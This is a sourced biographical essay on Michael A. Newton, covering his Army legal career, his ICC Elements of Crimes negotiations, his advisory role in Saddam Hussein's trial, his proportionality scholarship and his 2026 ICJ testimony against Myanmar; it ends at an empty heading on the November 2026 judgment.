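# Michael A. Newton: Army lawyer, war crimes official and law professor

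## What did Newton do as an Army lawyer and State Department official?

Michael A. Newton is an American lawyer and retired Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at Vanderbilt University Law School in Tennessee. He advised the court that tried Saddam Hussein, testified as an expert in the International Court of Justice's genocide case against Myanmar, and has taken part in the debate over banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. He did most of this work after two decades in the Army, which he spent mostly as a judge advocate.

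### The law a judge advocate applies

A judge advocate is a military officer who is also a lawyer. Some prosecute or defend soldiers at courts-martial, and others advise commanders. The Army's judge advocates belong to the Judge Advocate General's (JAG) Corps. Since the Vietnam War, the advisers have moved closer to the fighting. A lawyer in what the Army calls operational law sits with the staff planning a mission and advises on what the unit may attack, whom it may detain and what property it may take. David Scheffer, the State Department's first Ambassador-at-Large for War Crimes Issues, was Newton's superior for a while. In a lecture to judge advocates printed in the *Military Law Review* (2001), he said they had to know the law of armed conflict "with precision" and protect their commanders throughout an operation.

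The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*, governs how war may be fought. A separate body of rules, *jus ad bellum*, governs when a state may resort to force, so a soldier can fight lawfully in an unlawful war. Under the rule of distinction, forces may aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Military necessity permits the force needed to achieve a lawful military aim, within the limits the law sets.

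Suppose a mortar crew is shelling an infantry company from a farmyard, and a family is sheltering in the house next door. The crew is a lawful target, and so is the yard while the crew is firing from it, but the house is not. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in a ruling collected by the Case Matrix Network, that a building loses its protection because of how it is used, not where it is. The company commander has to weigh the probable deaths next door against the value of stopping the mortar, and consider whether a smaller weapon, a delay or a warning would spare the family. If the crew leaves, necessity would not excuse burning the farm afterwards, because doing so would serve no military aim. The commander makes all these judgements quickly and on partial information. Newton's best-documented dispute as a negotiator was over how harshly a court should later review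 such judgements.

### From a tank battalion to the Army's law school

The best early record of Newton's career is the author's note to his article in the same March 2001 issue of the *Military Law Review*. He graduated from West Point in 1984 and spent three years with a tank battalion at Fort Carson, Colorado, as a platoon leader and company executive officer. In 1987 he entered the Funded Legal Education Program, through which the Army pays for serving officers to attend law school, and he earned a law degree from the University of Virginia in 1990. The Army then posted him to its Special Forces Command at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, where he worked until 1993. He rose to chief of operations and international law there, and in 1992 he served as judge advocate of the 7th Special Forces Group.

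The Gulf War took place during the first months of that posting. According to *Michael Newton*, a speaker's biography from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, he served at Fort Bragg in support of units taking part in Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. He later went to northern Iraq on Operation Provide Comfort, which brought aid and protection to Kurdish civilians after Saddam Hussein's forces crushed their uprising.

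From 1993 to 1995 Newton was the lawyer for the 194th Armored Brigade at Fort Knox, Kentucky. During that time he organized and led training in human rights and rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, for the multinational troops and police going into Haiti. It is less clear whether he went there himself. The U.S. Arctic Research Commission, a federal advisory body on which he later sat, lists Haiti as one of his deployments in its biography *Michael A. Newton, JD*, but WGBH mentions only that he taught people bound for Haiti.

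The International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, credits Newton in a short biography with over 500 cases as a military prosecutor between 1991 and 1995. That is about two a week for five years, so the figure presumably includes guilty pleas and minor matters as well as contested trials. None of the posts listed for those years in the 2001 author's note has a prosecutor's title, though he may well have prosecuted cases as part of them. No independent count of the cases was found.

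After earning a master's degree at the Judge Advocate General's School in Charlottesville, Virginia, where the Army trains its lawyers, Newton stayed on from 1996 to 1999 to teach international and operational law. His students were officers who would give commanders the kind of advice he had given at Fort Bragg.

### The Office of War Crimes Issues

In 1999 Newton moved to the State Department's Office of War Crimes Issues. The Clinton administration had created Scheffer's ambassadorship in 1997 to deal with serious violations of the law of armed conflict worldwide. The office coordinated American support for the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, helped negotiate new courts for Cambodia and Sierra Leone, and led the American side in the talks on the ICC. Scheffer also chaired an interagency working group on preventing atrocities.

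Biographies of Newton disagree about how long he worked at the State Department. The U.S. Arctic Research Commission lists continuous service from January 1999 to August 2002, WGBH gives an end date of August 2000, and the ICC lists two periods, 1999–2000 and 2001–2. According to the author's note in his 2001 article, Newton was on an Army study programme at the University of Virginia when it went to press, working towards a further law degree. Two tours separated by an academic year would fit all three biographies, if WGBH's covers only the first tour and the Commission's combines the two.

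Agreement among biographies doesn't settle such questions, because the biographies may share a source. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal association that has hosted Newton as a speaker, notes on its page that the person described usually supplies the text, and its account of his career matches the Arctic commission's almost word for word. Scheffer's lecture is better evidence. Newton was in the audience when Scheffer named him as one of the JAG officers who had worked in the office and on the delegation to the ICC talks.

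The evidence for two other assignments is weaker. One concerned Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, whom the UN tribunal indicted in May 1999 over crimes in Kosovo. WGBH says Newton was the liaison between the FBI and the tribunal and deployed into Kosovo for the forensic fieldwork. Vanderbilt Law School's *Michael Newton appointed to board of advisors* uses similar wording. *Profile of Invited Expert "Newton"*, from the ICC Forum, a website that hosts debates on the court's legal problems, mentions the liaison role but not the deployment. NATO troops entered Kosovo only in June 1999, after the tribunal had announced the charges, so the fieldwork must have gathered evidence for an existing indictment. No known record outside the biographies confirms Newton's part in it.

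The other assignment was in Sierra Leone, where the UN and the government were setting up a special court for crimes committed in the country's civil war. The UN's *Letter dated 6 March 2002 from the Secretary-General* (2002) records a planning mission there from 7 to 19 January 2002, which dealt with premises, security, the prosecutor's office and the start-up of the court. UN News reported in *Sierra Leone* that experts travelled with representatives of the states on the court's management committee. The United States was one of those states, and several biographies name Newton as its representative. The date falls within his second tour, and the list of members appended to the mission's report would show whether he took part. Macmillan's *Prof. Michael A. Newton*, a publisher's page, also credits him with a "key role" in negotiating the court's statute. The planning mission does not support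 that claim, because it dealt with how to open and run the court.

Newton left the State Department in 2002 and taught international law at West Point. He served in the Army from May 1984 until 2005. By then he had begun helping Iraqi jurists with the statute of the court that would try Saddam Hussein.

### Drafting the Elements of Crimes

Newton's work most clearly influenced a legal text in the case of the Elements of Crimes, which lists what must be proved for each crime before the ICC. States had adopted the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in July 1998 by 120 votes to seven, with the United States voting against. The treaty names and briefly describes the crimes, and its Article 9 provides for a separate document to spell them out for the judges. A preparatory commission met at UN headquarters to write it. Hall (2017), in *The First Five Sessions of the UN Preparatory Commission*,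 dates the opening session to February 1999, a month after Newton arrived at the State Department, and the adoption of the draft to 30 June 2000.

American officials badly wanted this document. Their main complaint about the Rome Statute was that the court could try soldiers and officials of a country that had never joined it. In the *Military Law Review* lecture, Scheffer explained that the delegation had insisted on the Elements, and led the talks on them for two years, to make sure that the crimes were "legitimate, actionable crimes". American soldiers might one day face these charges, and a precise list of what a prosecutor had to prove would help protect them. Scheffer therefore staffed the delegation with more military lawyers than any other country brought.

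Newton's 2001 article describes some of the bargaining. Delegates argued at length over whether to use "perpetrator" or "accused", and chose "perpetrator". Some held that "international criminal law" was too vague to appear in the document, but the phrase went in as part of a reminder that the court should construe crimes against humanity strictly. Newton criticized how the treaty itself was produced, as a take-it-or-leave-it text finished at two in the morning on the conference's last day. But he argued that the court could coexist with national sovereignty if it left states the first chance to try their own people.

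Accounts of Newton's share in the Elements differ. The 2001 author's note says he "assisted with drafting and negotiating" them, while later biographies describe a larger role. The ICC Forum's says he "helped negotiate" the document as part of the delegation, the U.S. Arctic Research Commission's says he "negotiated" it, and the ICC's calls him one of "the two U.S. delegates" who did so. The ICC's description is hard to reconcile with the size of Scheffer's delegation unless it refers only to the people who handled this document, which is possible. No known published record of the talks settles the question. The 2001 wording is the safest to rely on because it is the most modest and the closest to the events.

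### The fight over "imperative military necessity"

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to destroy or seize an enemy's property unless this is "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war", a phrase from the Hague Convention of 1899. In the Elements, the negotiators had to turn this phrase into something a prosecutor could prove. According to an essay Newton wrote well over a decade later, some civilian delegates proposed allowing the seizure of civilian property only in a case of "imperative military necessity". He opposed the wording.

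Suppose a lieutenant with wounded soldiers takes a farmer's truck to get them to a field hospital. Under the ordinary standard, a court would ask whether the military situation required the truck. With "imperative" added, a prosecutor could argue that the need was real but not imperative, because a convoy was due in two hours and the wounded would probably have lasted until then. The lieutenant had no way of knowing whether the convoy would arrive.

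Newton (2015), in *Back to the Future*, gives three reasons for resisting the proposal to split military necessity into grades. First, he argues, nothing in the drafting history of the Rome Statute suggests that its drafters meant to change existing law. Second, grades would have put a "doubly high wall" in front of commanders and paralysed operations, because soldiers would have had to decide both whether an act was necessary and whether it was necessary enough. Third, the latter question has no objective answer, so commanders would have faced personal criminal liability, after the fact, for judgements made in good faith. Newton attributes the proposal to a belief that military necessity had no acceptable place in military decisions. His source for this is an earlier chapter of his own, so it is an opponent's account of the other side's motives.

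The other side had a better case than this suggests. "Imperatively" was already in the treaty and had been in the law since 1899. If the drafters in Rome meant to leave the old law alone, they meant to keep that word, and the softer wording was arguably the change. Newton's appeal to the drafters' intentions is also hard to square with his 2001 complaint that much of the treaty had never been properly debated. The disputed phrase wasn't new, either. Elsewhere in the 2015 essay, Newton notes that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows certain exceptions for "imperative military necessity". He could fairly reply that treaty-makers who want the stricter standard can write it explicitly, and that "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war" can be read as a single test without degrees of necessity. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on too fine a distinction to support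 a prediction of paralysis.

The worry about hindsight is harder to dismiss, though courts had dealt with it before. Schmitt (2010), in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law*, discusses the Hostage Case, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals after the Second World War. The tribunal held that destruction of property had to be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war. Yet it acquitted one of the generals, Lothar Rendulic, of the charge of devastating northern Norway in 1944. The Soviet pursuit he feared never came, but the judges considered how the situation had looked to him at the time. The strict standard still allowed for honest mistakes. Hayashi (2010), in *Requirements of Military Necessity in International Humanitarian Law and International Criminal Law*, adds that the Yugoslav tribunal handled pleas of necessity effectively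 even in complicated cases of destruction during combat. This is weaker evidence against Newton, because that tribunal generally applied the formula without the word "imperative".

The Elements as adopted used the wording the American side wanted. For crimes in a civil war, the prosecutor must show that the destruction or seizure of property "was not required by military necessity". But ICC judges returned to the treaty's stricter wording in March 2014, when they convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, of crimes that included the destruction of villagers' property. In the passage of the judgment that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, they held that only "imperative" reasons, where the perpetrator has "no other option", could justify such destruction. They also required the prosecution to disprove necessity and said they would judge each case on its facts, such as whether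 anyone had been defending the property. This leaves a commander acting in good faith some of the protection that Newton had wanted.

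## What was Newton's part in the trial of Saddam Hussein?

Newton worked with the Iraqi High Tribunal from its founding. He helped with its legal texts, taught its judges, advised them during the trial and appeal, and later co-wrote a book about the case. But dozens of other Americans also helped, and some descriptions of Newton's role credit him with work that was mostly theirs.

### An Iraqi court set up under occupation

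In December 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led government of occupied Iraq, authorized the Iraqi Governing Council to create the court. The Authority had picked the Council's 25 members. The Council issued the court's statute on 10 December, three days before American soldiers captured Saddam near Tikrit. An elected assembly revised the statute in 2005, and the final version took effect on 18 October, the day before the trial opened.

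American officials had decided early on that Saddam should face an Iraqi court. ABA Journal's *Rough Justice*, an account based largely on interviews with the advisers, gives two reasons. The ICC could not try crimes committed before 2002. And an international court would have spared the leaders the death penalty, while Iraqi courts could still have executed the subordinates who carried out their orders.

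The court's statute took its definitions of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes from the Rome Statute, and the drafters added some vaguer Iraqi offences, such as squandering public assets (Human Rights Watch, *Judging Dujail*, 2006). Human Rights Watch objected that prosecutors could use the Iraqi offences for political ends. Newton (2006), in *The Iraqi High Criminal Court*, took them as strong evidence that Iraqis had shaped the statute, because Iraqi lawyers had demanded them. Both points can be right, since offences that Iraqis asked for can still be vague.

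The procedure was also Iraqi and followed a civil-law model, in which judges do much of the work American lawyers do. An investigative judge collects evidence for and against the accused in a dossier. Five trial judges then review it and may treat a witness statement in it as if the witness had given it in court. Lawyers question witnesses only through the judges. The accused therefore depend heavily on the investigative judge to look for evidence in their favour.

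### The Dujail case

On 8 July 1982 gunmen tried to kill Saddam as he visited Dujail, a town north of Baghdad. His security forces detained nearly 800 men, women and children, and later exiled about 400 of them to the southern desert. The Revolutionary Court sentenced another 148 men and boys to death after a summary trial, and the state executed most of them in 1985. It also bulldozed orchards and homes.

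The Dujail case was small compared with the Anfal campaign of 1988, in which Iraqi forces killed between 50,000 and 100,000 Kurdish civilians. Ra'ed Juhi, the chief investigative judge, suggested starting with Dujail in the late summer of 2004. The American prosecutors working with him had never heard of it, but they saw its advantages. They told the ABA Journal that the regime had kept execution orders, so they would need few exhumations and fewer witnesses, and that the new judges could learn on a manageable case.

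The case was less simple than they had hoped. A judge told Human Rights Watch that the trial chamber found the dossier too thin in July 2005 and sent it back, but that the appeals judges, under "intense political pressure", ordered the trial to proceed. Adding Saddam as a defendant also ended any chance of a quiet first case.

The trial of Saddam and seven others for crimes against humanity began on 19 October 2005. Saddam's main defence was that a leader at war could act against a town that harboured assassins. *Foreword*, an introduction to the lessons of the trial, recounts that the judges rejected this defence because the measures were disproportionate and no imminent danger required them. On 5 November 2006 they sentenced Saddam, his half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti and the former chief judge of the Revolutionary Court to death. They gave the former vice-president, Taha Yassin Ramadan,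 a life sentence and three minor officials 15 years each, and acquitted the eighth man. The appeals judges upheld Saddam's sentence on 26 December, and Iraqi officials hanged him on 30 December.

### What Newton did, and what others did

According to his U.S. Arctic Research Commission biography, Newton began working with Iraqis in November 2000, more than two years before the invasion. He was the senior member of a team teaching international law to Iraqis who had started to think about trials and a new constitution. He was probably between his two tours at the State Department at the time. The biography is the only known source for the course.

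His part in drafting the statute is harder to establish. The ABA Journal and several biographies say he helped. Newton himself says a subcommittee of the Governing Council, under a Judge Dara, led the drafting. It took advice from British and American lawyers at the Authority and from experts abroad. Human Rights Watch says Salem Chalabi, the court's first administrator, was prominent in the drafting.

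Newton was in Baghdad in December 2003, when the Council announced the finished statute. A paper on the Federalist Society's site describes a seminar that a US defence institute held there for 96 Iraqi judges, prosecutors and lawyers, timed for the announcement. They were among the first people outside the Council to read the statute. Newton's description of the jurists who met in Baghdad that month fits this seminar, so he may well have taught at it. If he helped with the 2003 text, he must have done so before the announcement, possibly from the United States. Any later drafting would have been on the rules of procedure or the 2005 revision.

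He also trained the judges, but he did not run the training. The Regime Crimes Liaison Office, the US embassy unit that supported the court, organized the courses under Gregory Kehoe, a former war crimes prosecutor. Four days before the first course, in London in October 2004, the UN barred staff of its Yugoslav tribunal from teaching, and Kehoe had to find replacements. One was Michael Scharf, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who opposed the death penalty and had questioned the legality of the invasion. Eric Blinderman, the office's chief legal counsel, recruited instructors and worked out the rules of evidence with Juhi. The publisher therefore gives Newton and Scharf too much credit when it writes, in the text on Barnes & Noble's *Enemy of the State* page, that they "led an elite team of experts" for a year. Scharf cannot have helped write the 2003 statute either, because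 he agreed to take part only after reading it.

Newton's last role was adviser to the judges. The U.S. Arctic Research Commission calls him International Law Adviser to the Judicial Chambers from 2006 to 2008, though other accounts say this work ended in 2007. But in November 2006, Human Rights Watch counted only two appointed advisers from outside the embassy's office. One had joined the trial chamber shortly before the trial and had since left, and the other had worked with the defence since April 2006. Newton doesn't obviously match either. He may have come through the embassy's office, visited without a formal appointment, or received the title after the report went to press. The ABA Journal says he worked with the appeals court.

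The appeal was the weakest part of the proceedings. Sissons and Bassin (2007), in *Was the Dujail Trial Fair?*, describe a 20-page ruling that dismissed all the complaints about fairness in one short paragraph. The defence had 11 days to study a judgment of nearly 300 pages and file its appeal. The appeals judges also ordered the trial chamber to raise Ramadan's life sentence to death, and gave no reasons. Newton can't fairly be blamed for the ruling, because advisers could not bind the judges and there is no known record of what he told them.

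### *Enemy of the State*

Newton and Scharf published *Enemy of the State: The Trial and Execution of Saddam Hussein* in September 2008. The book covers events from the fall of Saddam's statue in Baghdad to his hanging, and ends by comparing the trial with Nuremberg. Newton narrates the first chapter, which describes his time in Baghdad in December 2003, when Iraqis showed him worn photographs of relatives who had disappeared. Reviewers singled out the chapter "Disorder in the Courtroom", a day-by-day account of the trial's worst period.

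The title comes from the end of the trial. Saddam's private lawyers were boycotting the court, and a public defender stood up to give the closing argument. Saddam told the lawyer he would consider him an enemy of the state if he gave it. Scharf told this story in Schultze's radio interview *More than a witness to history*, and said the lawyer shook with fear but spoke for four hours, so well that one defendant went free. According to Human Rights Watch, a foreign adviser had substantially written the closing statements for the court's defence lawyers. When some defendants said so in court, the presiding judge denied it. The lawyer still took a risk by speaking, but the speech also showed how much the court depended on foreigners.

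Newton and his co-author Scharf had to deal with the death penalty, which Scharf opposed and which had cost the court most of its foreign help. The Authority had suspended executions in June 2003, and the interim Iraqi government restored them in August 2004. After that, European governments other than Britain gave the court little help. In a separate article, *Near Term Retrospective on the Al-Dujail Trial*, Newton calls Saddam's execution "botched". Officials hanged him on the first day of a Sunni religious holiday, despite an Iraqi law against it, while some of those present taunted him. Newton argues that this does not negate the public trial that preceded it.

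### Was the trial fair?

In the book, Newton and Scharf concede that the trial was "at times rudimentary in its applications" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Enemy of the State*, 2008), but they defend it against the Human Rights Watch report. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Enemy of the State*, they reply that Iraqi viewers could watch the whole trial on television, and that the judge faced defendants and lawyers set on disrupting it.

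Both points are true, and the second is important. Sissons and Bassin, who criticised the court's procedure, also fault the private lawyers for walkouts and political tactics. But Human Rights Watch had said that it was concerned about fairness, not the shouting, and neither reply answers its main complaints. The defendants did not get proper notice of the charges. The court disclosed evidence late, sometimes on the day it was used, and televising the trial did not give the defence more time. The court also read statements from nearly thirty absent witnesses into the record.

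Newton's separate article answers some of the complaints more directly. He writes that the defence received the complete 1,100-page file more than 45 days before the trial. But according to Sissons and Bassin, a third of the dossier was illegible, and prosecutors later played recordings of Saddam without disclosing them first. Newton also praises the judgment for carefully testing each element of each crime. The two monitors found strong proof of what had happened in Dujail but weak proof of what several defendants had known or intended. The judges held, for example, that killing and torture were the probable result of any arrest by Ramadan's militia, because "no Iraqi had any doubt about that reality". This makes Newton's praise awkward, because he had helped the American delegation press for stricter proof than this in the ICC's Elements of Crimes, the model for the Iraqi court's own.

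Political interference was the trial's gravest problem, and Newton had foreseen it. In his 2006 article he warned that the statute's ban on former members of Saddam's Ba'ath party let outsiders vet the judges politically. In January 2006 the government's De-Ba'athification Commission had removed a judge who was about to take over the trial. That October it threatened four more, and the court replaced one of the Dujail judges during the final deliberations. Newton still thought it "unseemly paternalism" to presume that Iraqi judges would ignore defendants' rights. He was right that many of them tried hard, as Sissons and Bassin agree, but even the conscientious judges could not protect the trial from a government that could remove them.

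The critics have the stronger case, but their two studies are not fully independent. Human Rights Watch and the International Center for Transitional Justice, where Sissons and Bassin worked, pooled their observations and often interviewed people together.

### Insiders reviewing insiders

Most reviews of *Enemy of the State* were friendly. Davis, a lawyer, found Newton and Scharf "quite objective". A colleague of Scharf's wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that the book had persuaded him that an Iraqi court was the right choice.

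The most expert reviewers were insiders. Pelofsky and Blinderman (2009) reviewed the book for the *American Journal of International Law* in *Enemy of the State*. Eric Pelofsky had been deputy general counsel of the Coalition Provisional Authority in Baghdad, according to The Washington Institute's *Eric Pelofsky*. Blinderman, of the liaison office, had worked with the tribunal until December 2006. Their notes contain evidence against Newton's claim that the occupation authorities did not dictate the court. The order that authorized the court required the Iraqis to coordinate with the Authority before issuing rules of procedure or elements of crimes. During the occupation, the Authority's decrees would prevail over the court's judgments. The notes also explain that civil-law systems leave most cross-examination to the judges, which is relevant to the complaint about witnesses.

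As advisers, Newton and Scharf could report what outsiders never saw, and they did not hide their roles. Before taking the job, Scharf had also insisted that the US government could not censor his book. But both men still had an interest in the court's reputation. On 18 December 2006, eight days before the appeals ruling, they published *The Iraqi High Tribunal's Dujail Trial Opinion*, a commentary on the judgment under appeal. If Newton was already advising the appeals judges, he was commenting publicly on a case he was helping them with.

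Memory is also a problem, because Scharf has told the same story in two different ways. He told the ABA Journal that an American instructor in London urged the judges to behave like pit bulls, and that they walked out at being compared to dogs. In the radio interview, he said that he was the instructor, that it happened in Stratford-upon-Avon, and that the interpreter refused to translate the remark because the judges would walk out if he did. The story is trivial, but the discrepancy is a good reason to check the book's private scenes against other evidence where any exists.

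### Later work on ISIS cases

Newton kept up his Iraqi contacts. When rumours spread that ISIS had executed the judge who presided over Saddam's trial, Newton rejected them in *Not a Scratch*, an article for the Daily Beast. According to the U.S. Arctic Research Commission, he helped document ISIS crimes in the days after Yazidis fled towards Mount Sinjar in August 2014. Later, on a State Department grant, he worked with Iraqi judges to help their courts try ISIS and other terrorism cases in line with human rights law.

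A Vanderbilt Law School notice mentions this work together with a 300-page manual by students in his International Law Practice Lab. The notice cites a newspaper article of 13 December but gives no year. Two of the students were due to graduate in 2022, so the article probably appeared in 2020 or 2021. The notice describes the manual as a resource for lawyers prosecuting cases in international criminal tribunals, so it is doubtful that the students wrote it for the Iraqi judges.

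## What has Newton taught, written and testified since joining Vanderbilt?

Newton joined Vanderbilt after leaving the Army in 2005. He is a Professor of the Practice of Law, a rank for teachers qualified largely by their professional work, and he directs the law school's International Legal Studies Program and its International Law Practice Lab. Students in the Practice Lab do research and drafting for outside clients, such as judges, lawyers and governments. The 300-page prosecutors' manual was one of their projects. The Federalist Society credits Newton with more than 90 publications, including op-eds as well as books.

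Newton is on the ICC's list of approved counsel. He worked for the defence in the appeal of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former Congolese vice-president. In June 2018 the court acquitted Bemba of responsibility for his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic. In 2019 Newton published an edited volume of commentary on the Law of War Manual, the Defense Department's guide for American forces. He sat on the U.S. Arctic Research Commission from August 2020 to September 2021.

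### Two rules with one name

Newton wrote *Proportionality in International Law* (2014) with Larry May, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war. Lawyers use the term "proportionality" when discussing self-defence, human rights, sanctions and the choice of targets in battle. Newton and May argue that its meaning varies by field, and that the rule in the law of armed conflict differs from the others. People most often confuse that rule with the proportionality rule in *jus ad bellum*, the law on when states may resort to force.

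In *jus ad bellum*, proportionality limits a state's whole response to an armed attack. A government may use the force it needs to stop the attack and defend itself, but its campaign must not go far beyond that in scale, length or reach. All the destruction counts, including the deaths of enemy soldiers. In 2003 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, applied this test to an American operation against Iranian oil platforms and ships. The judges held that the operation was a disproportionate response to a mine that had badly damaged one American warship but killed no one.

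Under the law of armed conflict, the commander applies the rule to each attack separately. Enemy soldiers' deaths do not count, and it does not matter who started the war. If a just cause allowed a commander to kill more civilians, both sides would claim that allowance, since nearly every government believes or says its cause is just.

Suppose one country's army fires rockets at a town across the border and kills five people. The other country's air force finds the launcher, still firing, beside a row of houses, and its planners expect a strike to kill two civilians. Under the law of armed conflict, they weigh those two deaths against the value of stopping a launcher that is killing people in the town, and the strike is very probably lawful. Under *jus ad bellum*, the government must ask whether its whole response, including the strike, exceeds what it needs to stop the rockets, and a single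 strike on the launcher easily passes that test.

The answers can differ from each other when the facts change. If the rockets stop for good and the air force goes on bombing ports and airfields for a month, the campaign could fail the *jus ad bellum* test even if every bomb hits a military target and no civilian dies. If instead the launcher has broken down and 40 people are sheltering in the houses, destroying it would gain little and could kill dozens. The attack would then violate the law of armed conflict even though the country is defending itself against aggression.

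Newton and May conclude that lawyers should keep the battlefield rule separate from the other rules that share its name. They are right, because a critic who calls a war "disproportionate" when one side has lost far more people than the other hasn't yet shown a violation of either rule. But a commander who keeps the rules separate still has to decide how many deaths are too many.

### How much freedom should a commander have?

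Newton took up that problem in the article *Reframing the Proportionality Principle* (2018), arguing that the rule marks the outer limit of a commander's discretion. Within that limit, reasonable officers may choose differently and all act lawfully, so a court should not convict one of them just because the judges would have chosen otherwise.

The treaties give this reading some support. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks expected to cause "excessive" civilian harm, which is a looser standard than an even balance. The Rome Statute sets a higher bar for criminal punishment, requiring a prosecutor to show that the expected harm was "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage.

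In *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Jeroen van den Boogaard, a Dutch specialist in the law of armed conflict, argues for a reading that protects civilians more. The disagreement matters most in close cases. Say a strike on a radio relay would slow the enemy's orders for a day and probably kill six people in the flats below. Some competent officers would approve it and others would refuse. If the rule is only an outer limit, the officers' disagreement is itself a reason to treat the strike as lawful. On a more protective reading, an officer who approved it would need a convincing reason why one day's delay was worth six lives.

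Newton's reading works better for a judge deciding whether to send an officer to prison than for an officer deciding whether to attack. An officer who learns only the outer limit may come to treat everything short of it as acceptable. The protocol partly guards against this by separately requiring feasible precautions. If waiting until the residents leave for work would spare them without giving up any military advantage, the officer must wait, even if six deaths would not have been excessive.

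Deferring to a commander also means assuming that the commander was honestly pursuing a military aim. In January 2026 Newton appeared before the ICJ to argue that an army's stated aim was false.

### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. In August 2017 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police posts there. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a West African country, sued Myanmar in November 2019 on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury. The ICJ rejected that objection in 2022, holding that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another for breaking it.

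UN News (2026) reported that The Gambia's attorney general, Dawda Jallow, told the judges at the opening of the final hearings that the case was "not about esoteric issues of international law". Its outcome still depended on a technical issue, the proof of intent. Under the 1948 convention, killing members of a group is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such. Governments rarely write down such an intention, so judges usually have to infer it from conduct. The ICJ accepts that inference only if no other is reasonable.

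Earlier claimants had struggled with this test. In 2007 the court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica but did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it. In 2015 it rejected Croatia's claim against Serbia, partly because the attacks on Croats could be explained as an effort to drive them out. The Gambia's lawyers therefore had to show why the same explanation did not fit Myanmar. They pointed to extreme brutality, widespread sexual violence, the targeting of children and the burning of villages, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rohingya Genocide Case Moves to Judgment* (2026).

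Myanmar changed its explanation during the case, according to an article on proving genocide at Just Security, an American law and policy site. It had earlier argued that the evidence was consistent with an intent to deport the Rohingya, but later prepared to argue that the army had been fighting terrorism. The article suggests that the change could be decisive because of "party presentation", a court's reliance on the arguments the two sides choose to make. The expulsion argument had worked for Serbia, but a court that relies heavily on the parties might give it less attention once Myanmar stopped making it.

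Counter-terrorism was a more respectable defence than deportation, and it had a factual basis because the armed group and its attacks were real. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that gathers evidence of crimes in the country, includes the argument in its summary of the hearings, *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026). Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, also argued that the reports of a UN fact-finding mission, and the statements it had collected, fell below the standard of evidence the court should require, according to CNI News' *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026).

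### Newton's testimony

The Gambia called three witnesses and one expert, and Myanmar called one witness, according to IIMM's *ICJ* page on the case. Newton was the expert, and he testified in public on the afternoon of 22 January 2026.

Newton testified as an expert in open session on 22 January, though the court caused some confusion by listing that day among those with closed sessions. The timetable in the ICJ's *Public hearings on the merits of the case* (2025) marks the morning session, when the judges heard a witness, as closed, but not the expert's examination from 3 to 4.15 p.m. The court had said it would not broadcast closed sessions, and Vanderbilt Law School's *Professor Michael Newton Testifies in ICJ Hearings on The Gambia v. Myanmar* directs readers to a recording of Newton's testimony on UN Web TV.

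The same notice says that Newton had been an expert witness in "terrorism trials at the ICJ". That can't be literally right, because the ICJ does not try people. The Federalist Society's wording is safer because it mentions terrorism-related trials without naming that court.

Counter-terrorism was one of two innocent or less damning explanations of the army's actions that Newton had to address. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) reports that The Gambia's expert rejected it because the measures were excessive and aimed at destroying the group. An army looking for gunmen in a village might surround it, search the houses, detain suspects and even kill civilians in the crossfire. Newton told the judges that soldiers had killed infants and raped women in late pregnancy, neither of which helps an army fight gunmen.

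"Excessive" matters here for a different reason than in the law of armed conflict. A disproportionate attack may be a war crime, but it is not genocide unless the attackers also intended to destroy a protected group. As the Global Centre reports his argument, Newton treats the excess as evidence of purpose: the further the violence went beyond what was useful against the armed group, the less plausible it became that fighting that group was the reason for it.

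The other explanation was ethnic cleansing, the forcible removal of a population from an area. The fullest press account of Newton's answer is BNI's *Expert testifies at ICJ that Myanmar military actions demonstrate Genocidal Intent*, from Burma News International, a network of news outlets. Newton said the term was too weak. Removing people becomes genocide, he argued, when it comes with acts intended to destroy them as a group. He listed five signs of that intention:

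- the soldiers repeated the atrocities over a long period;
- the shootings, sexual violence and arson followed a similar pattern from place to place;
- the attackers singled out Rohingya civilians;
- they kept to one purpose, to terrorize and eliminate the population;
- the military and its allies took part systematically, which pointed to direction by the state.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A planned campaign of expulsion would also be repeated, similar from village to village, aimed at one group and run by the army. The fourth sign comes close to assuming the conclusion. The specific acts Newton described are stronger evidence, especially the killing of Rohingya who were already fleeing. Soldiers who only wanted people to leave would have had little reason to shoot them as they left. The killing of young children is also hard to explain as a way of fighting an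 armed group.

Newton was a little odd as a choice of expert, because the judges were experts in international law and did not need a law professor to define genocide. He was more useful as someone who had advised commanders and could compare Myanmar's operations with how armies fight insurgents. But he had not seen the events in Rakhine, and his opinion could be no better than the reports he relied on, so Staker's attack on the UN mission's evidence mattered to Newton's testimony as well.

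BNI reports Newton's answers to The Gambia's side but nothing from a cross-examination by Myanmar's lawyers, and no other known account describes one. The obvious questions would have been whether his five signs could distinguish genocide from expulsion, and how he could judge the army's purpose without access to its orders. The recording would show whether Myanmar's lawyers asked them.

### The judgment of November 2026

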